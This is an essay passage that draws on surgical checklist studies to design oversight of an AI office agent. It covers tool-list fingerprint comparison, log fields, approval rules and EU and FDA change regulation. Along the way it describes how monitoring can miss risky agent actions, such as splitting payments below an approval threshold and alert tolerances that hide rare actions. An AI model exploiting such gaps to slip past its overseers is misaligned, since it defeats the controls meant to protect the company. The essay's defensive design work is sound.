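The evidence from children's surgery is also hard to interpret. Lagoo, Lopushinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness and meaningful use of paediatric surgical safety checklists*, found no effect on complications in two Canadian studies. In a third study, hospitals in 17 developing countries adopted a checklist as part of a broad safety programme for heart surgery, and the odds of death fell by 29% in the first year. The heart patients were at much higher risk, and their hospitals introduced much more than a checklist, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the results.

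Follow-up in Ontario may have been too short, since teams may need more than half a year to form a habit. Urbach and colleagues waited three months after each hospital introduced its checklist and then studied the next three months. They also tried shorter and longer periods and got similar results, which makes this explanation less likely unless the habit takes years to form.

The implementation argument is the hardest to test because nobody watched the Ontario operations. The hospitals reported using a checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but it is unclear whether staff went through the items or mostly filled in forms. The results show that using the checklist did little for patients only if staff went through the items as often as reported.

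### What staff ticked and what they did

Ontario's 98% figure came from a coordinator at each hospital, often a nurse, who decided for each operation whether staff had completed the checklist. A single yes or no per operation doesn't show what staff did for each item. Other researchers have compared such records with what happened in the operating room and found large discrepancies.

In *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter, Hawkins and colleagues studied checklist use at a children's hospital. According to Biffl and colleagues, the hospital's records showed that staff completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time, but this hardly matched what an auditor observed. Lagoo and colleagues report that only 4 of 142 audits (3%) found more than half of the items done.

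In an earlier survey, over 90% of responding Colorado hospitals said they used the checklist. Biffl and colleagues organised 854 observations at ten hospitals in the state in 2012 and 2013. Most observers were theatre staff with no role in the operation, and the surgical team did not know the observers were keeping score, which should have limited the Hawthorne effect. The observers recorded each item separately, and the table shows how often teams covered items before the first incision, excluding cases where they did not apply.

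| Item | Share of operations |
|---|---|
| Correct patient and procedure | 95% to 99% |
| Site of the operation | 91% |
| Everyone stops other activity | 77% |
| Prevention of blood clots | 65% |
| Risk of the patient becoming too cold | 48% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 39% |
| Essential scans on display | 36% |
| Introductions | 30% |
| Need for a beta blocker, a heart drug | 23% |
| Expected blood loss | 19% |
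| Expected length of the operation | 16% |

Teams nearly always confirmed that they had the right patient. They did much worse on the items that involve discussing what might go wrong, a difference that an average over the whole list would hide. Biffl and colleagues suggest that surgeons skip items that seem pointless in routine work, such as introductions among people who operate together every week. They didn't record how complex each operation was, so they couldn't test the idea. Singer and colleagues found some support for it in South Carolina, where teams completed the procedural prompts more often in complex cases. Even with training and coaching, the teams there performed at least 80% of the items in only about half of the observed cases.

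Recordings can also be used to check whether teams follow the checklist. Salgado, Barber and Danic (2019), in *Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording*, used an audio recorder in the operating theatre and a standard scoring system. Møller and colleagues used video, and their results show that compliance varied greatly depending on what was measured. Surgical teams held the first two checklist pauses in all 45 operations and the third in 80%. On average, 76% of the people present stopped what they were doing, but the teams carried out fewer than half of the checklist items.

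Bekos and colleagues studied only the paperwork from a random sample of 103 gynaecological operations at the Vienna hospital, where the checklist was mandatory. They searched the patients' files for the checklist forms.

| Study | Reported or on file | Found on closer inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Pre-incision checks complete in 100% of operations | More than half of the items done in 3% of audits |
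| Salgado and colleagues | 97.6% compliance in earlier reports | Checklist carried out precisely 73.6% of the time |
| Møller and colleagues | 89% of items done | 47% of items done |
| Bekos and colleagues | Form on file for 93% of operations | All boxes ticked on 22% |

The last column mixes different measures, so the rows can't be used to rank the hospitals. The 22% in Vienna looks second worst, after the children's hospital, but it counts only forms with every box ticked. If staff tick each of 19 items 92% of the time, independently, only about a fifth of the forms will be complete (0.92¹⁹ ≈ 0.21). The Vienna forms may therefore have been no emptier than the records Møller and colleagues examined.

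A blank box does not prove that somebody skipped the step. Bekos and colleagues were not in the theatre, and they acknowledge that a team could have done a check without ticking it. Video evidence from Møller and colleagues suggests that staff also commonly tick boxes for checks they haven't done, at least when they fill in an electronic record, although Bekos and colleagues considered this "highly unlikely". A form with gaps may even be more accurate than a full one, and a manager who demands complete forms may get more ticks without getting more checks.

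Sign out is the weakest of the three pauses. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in over 90% of cases but performed sign out less than half of the time. In a New Zealand hospital that Bekos and colleagues cite, staff used the list at the start of 99% of operations and at the end of 2%. They attribute this to sign out having no clear moment. Before an incision, the team has an obvious point to stop, when someone picks up the scalpel, but at the end of an operation people drift away to other tasks.

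Hospitals can improve these numbers. Lagoo and colleagues reviewed six studies of attempts to raise compliance, and all six reported success, using feedback, education and solutions from staff. ECRI (2014), a patient safety organisation, reports that adherence at one children's hospital rose from 30% to 96% after the hospital customised the list and made clear who was responsible for what.

Teams normally customise a checklist to fix missing or unsuitable items, but here customising also went along with better fidelity. The problems at Levy and colleagues' hospital may explain why. Staff there were unsure about their roles and the checklist's purpose and timing, and the researchers also blamed the use of a list designed for adults. Newborn babies lose heat and fluid quickly during surgery, and a frightened child may not lie still while the team reads out questions. People who find that several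 items don't suit their patients may stop taking the others seriously, so a list that fits badly can lead to low fidelity as well as coverage gaps.

### Lists that nobody revises

The WHO expected hospitals to adapt its surgical checklist. To find out whether they had, Turley and colleagues interviewed 15 surgeons, 15 anaesthetists, 13 nurses and 8 administrators in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand in 2019 and early 2020. Most of the 51 had more than ten years' experience.

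Forty-five of them described changes to the checklist, but many of those changes were made when it was introduced. After that, a list could go unrevised for years. Staff often inherited it or received it from management and did not know what their hospital had changed or why. An Australian surgeon knew of no changes since the checklist first arrived. A Canadian surgeon knew of modifications but not whether an official modified version existed.

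Hospitals that did review their checklists often did so because something had gone wrong. One surgeon described an urgent review after "two or three instances of wrong-side surgery in a row". A British anaesthetist's team added items as soon as it had an incident. An anaesthetist in Australia struggled to persuade colleagues to pause before injecting a nerve block, and the pause was added to the checklist only after patients were harmed.

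When a hospital revises a checklist after an accident, nobody needs convincing that the new item matters, because the danger is real. But at least one patient has to be harmed or nearly harmed first, whereas the hospital could review the list when it adopts a new procedure. Lists that grow this way also reflect the accidents a hospital happens to have had, so a rare and catastrophic risk may stay off the list for decades.

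Some of the most useful changes removed a question or moved it to a time when the answer would be more useful. One New Zealand team deleted the question asking whether anyone had checked the anaesthetic machine, because a particular person already had that job and the question annoyed people. A British team moved the question about blood loss to a meeting before the operation. The anaesthetist explained that it is too late to start an hour's work matching blood once the patient is unconscious. A team in New Zealand moved the same question to the time out, when the surgeon is there to answer it.

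Managers made revision harder by ordering some interviewees to follow the standard list exactly. Software was also an obstacle. An Australian surgeon whose hospital had moved from paper to an electronic system complained that customising the list was slow and complicated, and that the hospital could not simply adopt a version that had succeeded elsewhere. Turley and colleagues also warn that an electronic checklist can become a box-ticking exercise.

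The interviews can't show how many checklists are out of date. The participants came from an earlier survey or from colleagues' recommendations, so they probably care about the subject more than most. The researchers also relied on what people remembered and didn't compare successive versions of the checklists. The study does establish that hospitals with experienced staff and a strong interest in safety can leave a checklist unchanged for years, even though its designers meant them to change it.

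### New operations need new checks

An old surgical checklist can miss the hazards of robotic surgery. The surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and controls instruments on robotic arms. In many urological and gynaecological operations, the patient lies steeply tilted, head down. Drapes and robotic arms hide much of the body, so staff may not notice if the patient slips and the patient's arm presses against a hard edge for hours. Patients have woken with nerve damage and, in rare cases, blindness.

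*The second "time-out"* (Song, Vemana and colleagues, 2013) proposed an extra pause three to four hours into long operations. The team turns on the lights and looks under the drapes to check the patient's position, padding and skin. The surgeon considers why the operation is taking so long and whether to change the approach, ask a colleague for help or take a break. The anaesthetist reviews blood loss and gives another dose of antibiotics, a step taken in only about one in five long operations at the time. Nurses count the instruments again and check the equipment.

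Several of these topics were already on a standard checklist, and the gap was in when they were checked. The WHO list has no pause between the first incision and the end of the operation. That works well enough for an hour's surgery, but pressure on a nerve builds up over time, and a patient who was positioned correctly at the time-out can be in danger four hours later.

Surgeons at Washington University in St. Louis had tried the second pause voluntarily for about a year. It could take as little as a few minutes, and those who used it liked it. Researchers were still studying whether it prevented injuries.

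Caesarean sections exposed different gaps, because the WHO list is written for one patient and a caesarean involves at least two. Obstetricians, anaesthetists and paediatricians have to work together, often at short notice at night, while other women on the ward are in labour. In *Adaptation of the World Health Organization (WHO) Safe Surgery Checklist*, Patel, Napolitano and colleagues (2024) kept the three pauses and nearly all the original items, and added tasks specific to childbirth. They tried the new list for two weeks, revised it and built it into the hospital's electronic records. The electronic system there evidently did not prevent a revision, though they concede that not every hospital can modify its records.

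In a real emergency, stopping to read out the full checklist could endanger the baby, so the team skipped the first pause and did as much of the second as time allowed. After feedback from staff, the hospital wrote a separate emergency form. Without it, staff would have had to delay the operation, leave boxes blank, or tick boxes for checks they hadn't done.

Use of the caesarean checklist rose above 95% within six months, according to the electronic records, though the findings of Møller and colleagues are a reason to treat that figure with some caution. The hospital also surveyed its staff before the change and a year later. The share who felt they had all the crucial information before an operation rose from 82% to 97%, and fewer complained about delays or about not knowing who was in charge. Only these 3 of the 17 questions showed a significant change. One significant result in 17 could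 easily occur by chance, so three are mildly encouraging. The study did not measure harm to mothers or babies.

*An intra-operative checklist for low-impact robotic urologic surgery* (Sorce, Peraire-Lores and colleagues, September 2026) lists 23 items for robotic operations on the urinary system, meant to reduce pain and speed up recovery. The items include checking pressure points, keeping the gas pressure in the abdomen low and reconsidering the patient's position after about 150 minutes of steep tilt or 210 minutes of surgery. The 210-minute mark falls within the window that Song and colleagues proposed 13 years earlier.

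The list came from a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals anonymously over several rounds and see the group's ratings before they vote again. The organisers invited 19 urologists and 2 anaesthetists. They accepted an item if its median score was at least 4 out of 5 and the middle half of the scores spanned no more than one point. They started with 21 items of their own and let the experts suggest others in free text. The experts suggested nine, and eight of those items made the final list. Without these suggestions, more than a third of the finished checklist would have been missing.

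Expert panels can leave things out. The panel proposed nothing about managing the patient's breathing or limiting the angle of tilt, although steep tilt makes breathing harder. Sorce and colleagues attribute this to the panel's makeup, which included only two anaesthetists. The panel also proposed nothing about how carefully the surgeon cuts, probably because such skill is hard to reduce to a checkbox, although it may matter more to the patient than anything on the list.

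Expert agreement also does not show that a checklist benefits patients, as Sorce and colleagues acknowledge. Randomised trials or systematic reviews support five of the 23 items, and another five rest on the panel's judgement alone. The panel accepted a nerve block for the abdominal wall even though a recent review of trials had found no meaningful effect on pain. Nobody has yet tested whether patients do better with the new checklist.

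Adding 23 items to the existing 19 also risks "checklist fatigue", which worries Sorce and colleagues. They have divided the list into three short pauses, which hospitals can fit into the ones they already hold, and made a named role responsible for each item. If staff already skip questions about blood loss and the length of the operation, a longer list could cover more risks but be followed less faithfully.

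### What carries over to software agents

The measurements of fidelity apply best to AI agents. A reviewer of the office agent's work, like a nurse with a form to file, is tempted to tick the boxes without doing the checks. A company that counts completed reviews therefore learns little about their quality, just as Ontario's 98% showed little about how carefully teams used the checklist. The experience with sign out suggests that reviews are easily skipped when they take place after the agent has finished, because no event forces anyone to do them. Software can force a review, for instance by keeping the task open until the review is complete, but the electronic records in theatre show that people still tick compulsory boxes carelessly.

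As in a long operation, a check at the start of an agent's task cannot show a risk that builds up during the work. Suppose a manager approves the office agent's plan in the morning and the agent works until the evening. If it makes forty payments of €900, none would trigger a rule about payments above €1,000, but together they come to €36,000. A pause after a few hours, or after a certain total, could reveal the risk.

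Waiting for an accident before revising a form is a worse policy for agents than for hospitals. Wrong-side surgery is obvious to the patient, so the hospital will hear about it. If the office agent pays the wrong supplier and no form mentions payments, the company may not find out for months, and until then nothing prompts it to revise the form. The office agent also changed faster, gaining eight tools in six months, whereas robotic surgery spread over many years.

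The greatest difference is that an operating theatre is full of people who can see the patient for themselves. An anaesthetist who sees the patient's blood pressure drop can tell the surgeon to stop, whether or not the checklist mentions it. The checklist's open questions encourage this. One surgeon told Singer and colleagues about an anaesthetist who used to sit silently through whole operations behind a raised screen, but now had to talk to the team at the start. People do not always use the opportunity, as the 39% for anaesthetists' concerns in Colorado shows.

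A missing item on a surgical checklist removes one of several safeguards, but an item missing from an AI agent's log or approval rules may have been the only one. When the office agent pays an invoice through the browser, no colleague is there to ask why the bank's website is open. A human reviewer might ask, but usually days later, and only if the record includes enough detail.

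## Comparing the tool list with the template at each change

Nobody watches the office agent work and can notice a hazard that the template omits, so the company has to check for missing rows itself. Software can do much of this work by keeping a copy of the tool list the company last approved, comparing it with the current list, and blocking new or changed tools until a person has placed them in the template.

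### The procedure

```
current  = every tool definition, fetched with the agent's own credentials
approved = the definitions saved at the last approval

for each tool in either list:
    only in current                        -> ADDITION
    only in approved                       -> REMOVAL
    in both, but the fingerprints differ   -> CHANGE UNDER THE SAME NAME

for each ADDITION or CHANGE:
    a person lists the action types the tool can perform
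    and maps each one to a row in the template
    if an action type has no fitting row: hold the release

for each REMOVAL:
    list the rows that no remaining tool needs

if nothing is on hold: save current as the new approved list
```

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the text of a definition. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code that changes if even one letter of the definition changes. The software should put the fields in a fixed order first, because a server may send the same definition with its fields rearranged. The company also needs to keep the full text, because fingerprints don't show what changed.

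Two servers may both offer a tool called "search", so the software should identify each tool by both server and name. A renamed tool will appear as a removal and an addition. This creates a little extra work, but it makes someone check whether the old row still fits.

When a tool's definition changes but its name doesn't, the software can't determine whether the meaning has changed. Correcting a spelling mistake alters the fingerprint, and so does adding a parameter for the recipient's bank account. The software can list changes to parameters and defaults first, but a person has to read the other changes too, because a new description can change how an agent uses a tool.

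If the company hosts the server, it can hold a release by keeping the old version. An outside server may already have replaced the tool, in which case the client has to block the new version. *Same Name, Different Server* recommends that clients also save each server's address and a fingerprint of its software package, and alert the user if either changes.

### Running it on the office agent

The company approved 12 tools at the start and the agent now has 20.

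| Result | Tools | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | None |
| Changed under the same name | 2 | Check whether the old row still fits |
| Addition | 8 | List the action types and find a row for each |
| Removal | 0 | None |

The original form has one row per tool, so all eight new tools would be on hold. If the form instead had one row for each action type in the company's log ("read", "write" and "message"), only the tool that pays invoices would be on hold. Of the other seven, two read data, three change internal records and two send messages.

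If the company first runs the comparison after six months, it finds the same ten differences, but the agent has already made its payments. The comparison should therefore run whenever the client fetches a new list and at the start of every session, because a client that ignores change notices may pick up new tools then.

The log schema and the approval rules are templates too, so adding a payment row to the review form isn't enough. The company needs a mapping that covers all three. Here is part of one, from the day the payment tool arrives.

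| Tool | Action type | Log field | Review question | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice viewer | Read | Document name | Was the document needed for the task? | None needed |
| Email | Message | Recipient | Did it go to the right person? | None needed |
| Payment tool | Move money | **Missing: amount** | **Missing** | **Missing** |

Software can check the log column if each rule comes with a list of the fields it depends on. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of rules that can be decided from a log. If two of the office's ten rules depend on the payment amount, the share is 80% until someone adds that field to the log. They also give each rule three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. A company should count the last group separately, because a report that lists only violations would show none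 for the two payment rules. Even when the share is 100%, some results may be undecided because a tool left a required field blank.

### Changes that the comparison misses

The comparison cannot detect a change like the one in DBHub, the database server whose definition stayed the same. A fingerprint of the software package would have shown that there was a new release, but not how its behaviour differed. It would also flag every harmless release, so the company would need someone to read release notes or test the tool. If a server runs on another organisation's machines, the operator has no package to fingerprint. The server's developers could change a payment tool so that it sends transfers immediately instead of only preparing them, and every saved fingerprint would still match.

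General-purpose tools are a bigger problem. No fingerprint changed when the accountant saved the bank password in the browser. The company can partly fix this by keeping a second list of what these tools can reach, including saved logins, access tokens and permitted network addresses, and comparing it in the same way. The bank login would then appear as an addition. Listing every installed program would be less useful, because routine updates would change the list so often that people would stop reading it. Neither list can include scripts that the agent may write later.

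The comparison also examines one tool at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations. Once the company has mapped its tools to action types, it can check pairs of types instead of pairs of tools. Four action types form only 6 pairs, while 20 tools form 190. One of the six, reading internal data and sending messages, could let the agent leak a document. A new tool that completes that pair deserves a closer look even if the template has a suitable row for it.

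Finally, the mapping can be wrong. If someone files the payment tool under "message" because it emails the supplier a confirmation, they will release the hold and leave the gap in place. For tools with irreversible effects, two people could do the mapping separately and compare their answers.

### Software that checks the records

Other programs start from the records instead of the tool list. OpenTelemetry's Weaver uses a machine-readable list of permitted fields. It can compare two versions of that list, which would have revealed the renamed provider field before the xAI alert stopped firing. It can also check records from a running system against the list. A team can add its own rules, such as requiring an action type in every record of a tool call.

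Weaver is good at finding schema drift, but it checks the form of a record, not whether the categories are adequate. Both identical shell records in the earlier example would pass.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system Google built to check the data that feed machine-learning models. The system drafts a schema from data a team already has and compares each new batch with it. When a batch does not fit, the system can propose an edit to the schema, and a person decides whether to accept the edit or correct the data.

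On the office agent's log, such a system would raise an alert the first day "payment" appeared as an action type and propose adding it to the list. This may be too convenient, because accepting the edit makes the log valid and clears the alert, while the review form still has no question about payments and the approval rules still don't mention them. Someone should therefore go back to the mapping whenever an edit is accepted.

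A team could also set up the check in a way that misses the payments. TensorFlow Data Validation, the open-source version, lets a team set the share of values that must come from the permitted list. At 99%, the 40 payments would raise no alert, because they make up only 0.4% of the month's 10,000 calls. That tolerance makes sense for misspelled city names but not for action types. Drafting the schema from a month that already includes payments would also hide the problem, because the schema would then list payments as permitted.

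*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a working draft that expires in February 2027, proposes a common log format for agents, but a company that adopted it would still need to compare its tool list with the template. The format gives every record one of seven action types: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error or lifecycle event. These types describe steps in the agent's operation and not their effects, so a payment and a calendar search are both tool calls. The company would have to add a field for the effect, which the draft allows for by recommending that programs preserve detail fields they don't recognise.

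Sharif's format also requires every record to include the agent's software version, to help people connect changes in behaviour with updates. But connecting another MCP server doesn't necessarily change that version. The office agent could go from 12 tools to 20 and still be version 2.1.0. Adding a fingerprint of the whole approved tool list to each session's first record would let an auditor find out later which tools the agent had.

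When software refuses an action because it is outside the agent's registered set, the draft lets the record list "ACTION_UNKNOWN" as the reason. A company could start counting these refusals straight away to learn which unlisted actions its agent has been attempting, then decide whether each one needs a row or should stay forbidden.

### How many rows the template needs

After finding eight new tools, the obvious repair is to add eight rows. A principle from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, suggests a better way to decide. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In its simplest form,

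number of outcomes ≥ number of situations ÷ number of responses

The formula assumes that one response never gives the same outcome in two different situations. Suppose an agent can produce six such situations and its reviewer has only three responses. There will be at least two different outcomes across the six situations, so the reviewer can't always get the one the company wants. Getting it every time would take at least six responses, and a form that helps the reviewer choose among them needs to distinguish all six situations.

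The assumption makes the law useful here. If the same response works equally well in two situations, the form doesn't need to separate them. A message sent by email and one sent through a chat tool both require someone to check the recipient and the content, so they can share a row. A €50 payment and a €5 million payment go through the same tool but should be treated differently, so they need separate rows. The number of rows therefore depends on how many different responses the company needs, which could be more or fewer than the number of tools.

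For the office agent, grouping by effect might give six rows.

| Effect | Response |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | Check a sample |
| Changes internal records | Compare the change with the request |
| Sends information outside the company | Check the recipient and the content |
| Moves up to €1,000 | Match the payment with its invoice afterwards |
| Moves more than €1,000 | A manager approves it beforehand |
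| Deletes data or gives someone access | The system's owner approves it beforehand |

Listing the browser in all six rows is awkward but accurate. If the company adds a second payment tool next month, the form already has rows for it, a log field for the amount and an approval rule. A form organised by tool name would need another revision.

Ashby's law gives only a minimum number of responses. A form with six rows can still prescribe the wrong ones, and a reviewer who can't tell from the log what the shell did won't know which row to use. Broad rows also hide differences. A newsletter and a customer's medical file both count as information sent outside the company, but if the medical file needs a stricter check, the row should be split.

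EU legislators faced a similar choice in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act and lists codes for the kinds of AI system an assessment body may examine. Systems that process text, images and sound have separate codes, but "Agentic AI" falls under a code for emerging technologies that the other codes don't cover. One code may be enough if the same experts can assess every kind of agent, but probably not if a hospital agent and a hiring agent need different experts.

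### Versions, expiry dates and dead rows

Each version of the template needs a number, and each completed form should include that number and the fingerprint of the tool list it was written for. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a form lacks a payment row because there were no payments or because its template predates that row. Readers can also use the version numbers to judge whether forms are comparable. For example, the company might go from version 2.0 to 2.1 when it adds a row, and to 3.0 when it changes what an existing row means.

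An expiry date forces somebody to look at the form even if no alert has arrived, but it is too slow to be the main safeguard. The earlier estimate was a 47% chance that at least one of five servers' registry entries changes in a month. If each month were independent, the chance over three months would be about 85% (1 − 0.53³). The true figure is probably lower because the same few servers keep changing. Still, a form valid for 90 days could easily be out of date for much of that time.

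The expiry date is most useful for catching changes that the tool comparison misses. Whoever renews the form can ask which accounts the browser is signed in to and what new programs the shell can run. If renewal only requires a signature, people will sign without checking, much as operating theatre staff tick boxes on a checklist. Requiring them to list the browser's current logins would make that harder. It would also give the company a reason to revise the form before an accident, whereas many hospitals revise theirs only after one.

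The company should also remove obsolete rows, since each one takes up a reviewer's attention. But a row with no entries for a year may still be needed. If the agent can delete a database but hasn't done so, the row covering deletion may matter a great deal one day. It is safer to remove a row only when no approved tool can still perform the action it covers. If the tool list includes a shell, very few rows will meet that condition, so the company will mostly be removing duplicates and questions about discontinued products.

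When a row is removed, its number should be retired. Google similarly advises developers who use Protocol Buffers to reserve the numbers of deleted fields so that nobody reuses them. If row 7 meant "faxes" last year and means "payments" this year, a program that adds up row 7 over both years will produce a meaningless total without reporting an error.

The main objection to revising the template is that it spoils comparison over time. A manager needs the same questions every month to tell whether the agent is making fewer mistakes. The objection has some force, and reviewers also need time to learn a new form. But how much a revision affects comparison depends on the kind of change. Suppose the company splits the row for messages, which had 200 entries and 4 errors, into internal and external messages.

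| Row | Messages | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 150 | 1 (0.7%) |
| External | 50 | 3 (6%) |
| Old row, by addition | 200 | 4 (2%) |

The old series continues because the two new rows add up to the old one. The company has also learned that external messages go wrong far more often. Adding a row for payments doesn't affect the message count either, if reviewers weren't already recording payments as messages. Merging rows or moving the boundary between them breaks the series.

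In those cases, reviewers can fill in both versions for the same month and measure the difference. Statisticians do this with causes of death. When the United States adopted a new international classification in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics coded a large set of 1996 deaths under both the old and new rules. Influenza and pneumonia accounted for about 30% fewer deaths under the new rules. Without the double coding, people might have mistaken that drop for medical progress. A company with detailed logs can also sort earlier months into the new rows, though it can't recover an amount that nobody recorded.

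A reasonable compromise is to add a missing action type immediately and make wording changes on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a quarter. If the office kept the form unchanged to preserve the trend, its reports would be comparable but would omit payments.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products or because its intended use is on a list of sensitive purposes in areas such as employment and education. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if the company also used it to rank job applicants.

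These duties don't apply yet, because the law adopted in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Sharif's draft, dated six weeks after that law, still gives August 2026. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, high-risk systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A company that launches a hiring agent in early 2027 might therefore bring it under the Act by connecting a powerful new tool in 2028.

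Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify situations that could create a risk or lead to a "substantial modification" of the system. A change in the tool list therefore seems worth logging, although the article doesn't mention tools. It specifies minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. Providers of other high-risk systems have to choose the fields themselves, so a log could meet the general requirement but lack a field for payments.

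The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but *Article 14* doesn't prescribe a form, an approval rule or a review interval. The provider must also identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market. Those measures could fully cover the launch version but nothing added later.

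The Act treats some changes after launch as substantial modifications. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition, which covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which still shows the wording from before July's amendments. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

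*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists external tools among the changes that may affect compliance, along with revised instructions to the model, altered safety filters and new arrangements for human oversight. Connecting a payment tool could therefore count, but each case would still need a judgement, and as of June 2026 the Commission had not yet published its guidelines. Its series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in which changes count, though the paper's list is hardly lenient.

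Whether a new tool requires a new assessment depends largely on how broad the provider made the first one, which Schnurr describes as a strategic choice. A provider that plans for "tools that move money" from the start may be able to add one later without a new assessment, while a provider that described only a document assistant may not. The choice also affects customers, because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. An operator who connects a new MCP server to a purchased hiring agent should therefore check whether the vendor's assessment allowed for it.

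Looking at one system at a time can also miss a combined change. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to warn staff if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The warning system uses the first system's score to set its alarm threshold. A routine update then improves the scores for elderly patients. The update is within the provider's plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification, and nobody has changed the warning system. But it now receives scores unlike those in its tests and may perform worse. The Act doesn't make clear who should check for this, so the hospital would be wise to do it.

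Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market and that its risks stay fairly stable. An agent whose tools change every month fits neither assumption well. Schnurr warns that general-purpose agents may also start contributing to a high-risk purpose that no one deliberately assigned to them. A company can at least notice this sooner if its mapping includes each tool's purpose as well as its effect.

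### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices with AI get approval for some future changes before making them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) is the final guidance on how to apply. A plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describing an earlier version of the guidance). If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Some other modifications still need a new application.

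The manufacturer has to decide which changes to propose and how to test them. The guidance covers only medical devices and, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, isn't legally binding. But the approach is spreading. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. It is less clear how well a list of planned changes would suit more open-ended systems. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale.

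An operator could use the same idea to reduce the work of comparing the tool list with the template. The office might decide in advance that a new tool can go live without a meeting if it only reads data from approved sources and passes a set test. Two of the eight new tools would qualify, leaving six for a person to examine. The plan would need a precise limit, because a read-only tool may not stay read-only. If the invoice viewer later gained a parameter for emailing a copy to any address, its fingerprint would change, it would no longer be read-only, and the release would go back on hold.

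## Estimating what the categories miss while the agent runs

The log of the office agent's calls may help show what the agent does with a browser or a shell it has had all along, which the company can't learn by comparing tool lists. The company can look in the log for calls that fit its categories badly, and use the number of very rare calls to estimate how many kinds of action it hasn't seen yet.

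### The share filed under "other"

The simplest signal is the share of actions that reviewers file under "other" or that match no category. A sudden jump is easy to notice, but the rate can stay flat even as the agent takes more actions that the categories don't cover. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 calls a month, and its payments rise from 40 in the first month to 120 in the third. At first the reviewers file every payment under "other", so the rate is 0.4%. Then some of them start using the messages category, and by the third month they file 80 of the 120 payments there. That leaves 40 under "other", so the rate is still 0.4%.

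Software can force actions into old categories too. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that sorts the steps of agents' runs into groups. One of its methods puts each new step in the existing group it most resembles, so the "other" rate is always zero. The system can instead use text patterns, which leave unmatched steps unassigned, or a model that can answer "None of these". A company that automates its sorting should choose a method that can leave a step unassigned.

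Broad categories hide new actions even when everyone uses them correctly. *ProbeAgent* (2026) found 107 groups of failures within the category "instruction violation". A list of categories can also miss the most common problems. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an early set of categories left out the kinds of failure that dominated the project's own records.

The company can check for forced entries by asking someone to describe a sample of filed actions without seeing which row the reviewer chose. If 8 of 200 "messages" are something else, 4% of that row is wrong, and none of those errors appear in the "other" rate. The company could start with the entries that least resemble the rest of their row. Dar's procedure for building groups includes reading such entries because they reveal whether a group mixes unrelated actions.

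### The chance that the next action is new

Suppose the company sorts one month's 10,000 calls by effect into 25 types, which are much narrower than the rows on its form. One type might be "changes a supplier's address" and another "sends a customer a quote". Six types occurred only once and three occurred twice. No tool changed during the month.

The Good–Turing estimate uses the types seen once:

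chance that the next call is of an unseen type ≈ types seen once ÷ all calls observed

For the office agent, that is 6 ÷ 10,000, or 0.06%. If the 10,000 calls were shuffled, the last one would be of a type not seen before it only if it were one of the six whose type appears only once. The chance of that is 6 in 10,000. The next real call is in nearly the same position as that last one, so its chance of being a new type is about the same.

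With a 0.06% chance of a new type on each call, the chance that at least one appears in the next 1,000 calls is 1 − 0.9994¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 45%.

Good (1953), in *The population frequencies of species*, published the method and gave Alan Turing much of the credit. According to Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, Turing had devised it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. *STADS* applies the method to software testing with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software in search of faults. A tester whose fuzzer has found nothing new for a week wants to know whether anything is left to find, much as an ecologist wonders how many species a survey has missed. In tests on six programs, with a combined running time of 8.2 months, the estimates were reasonably accurate.

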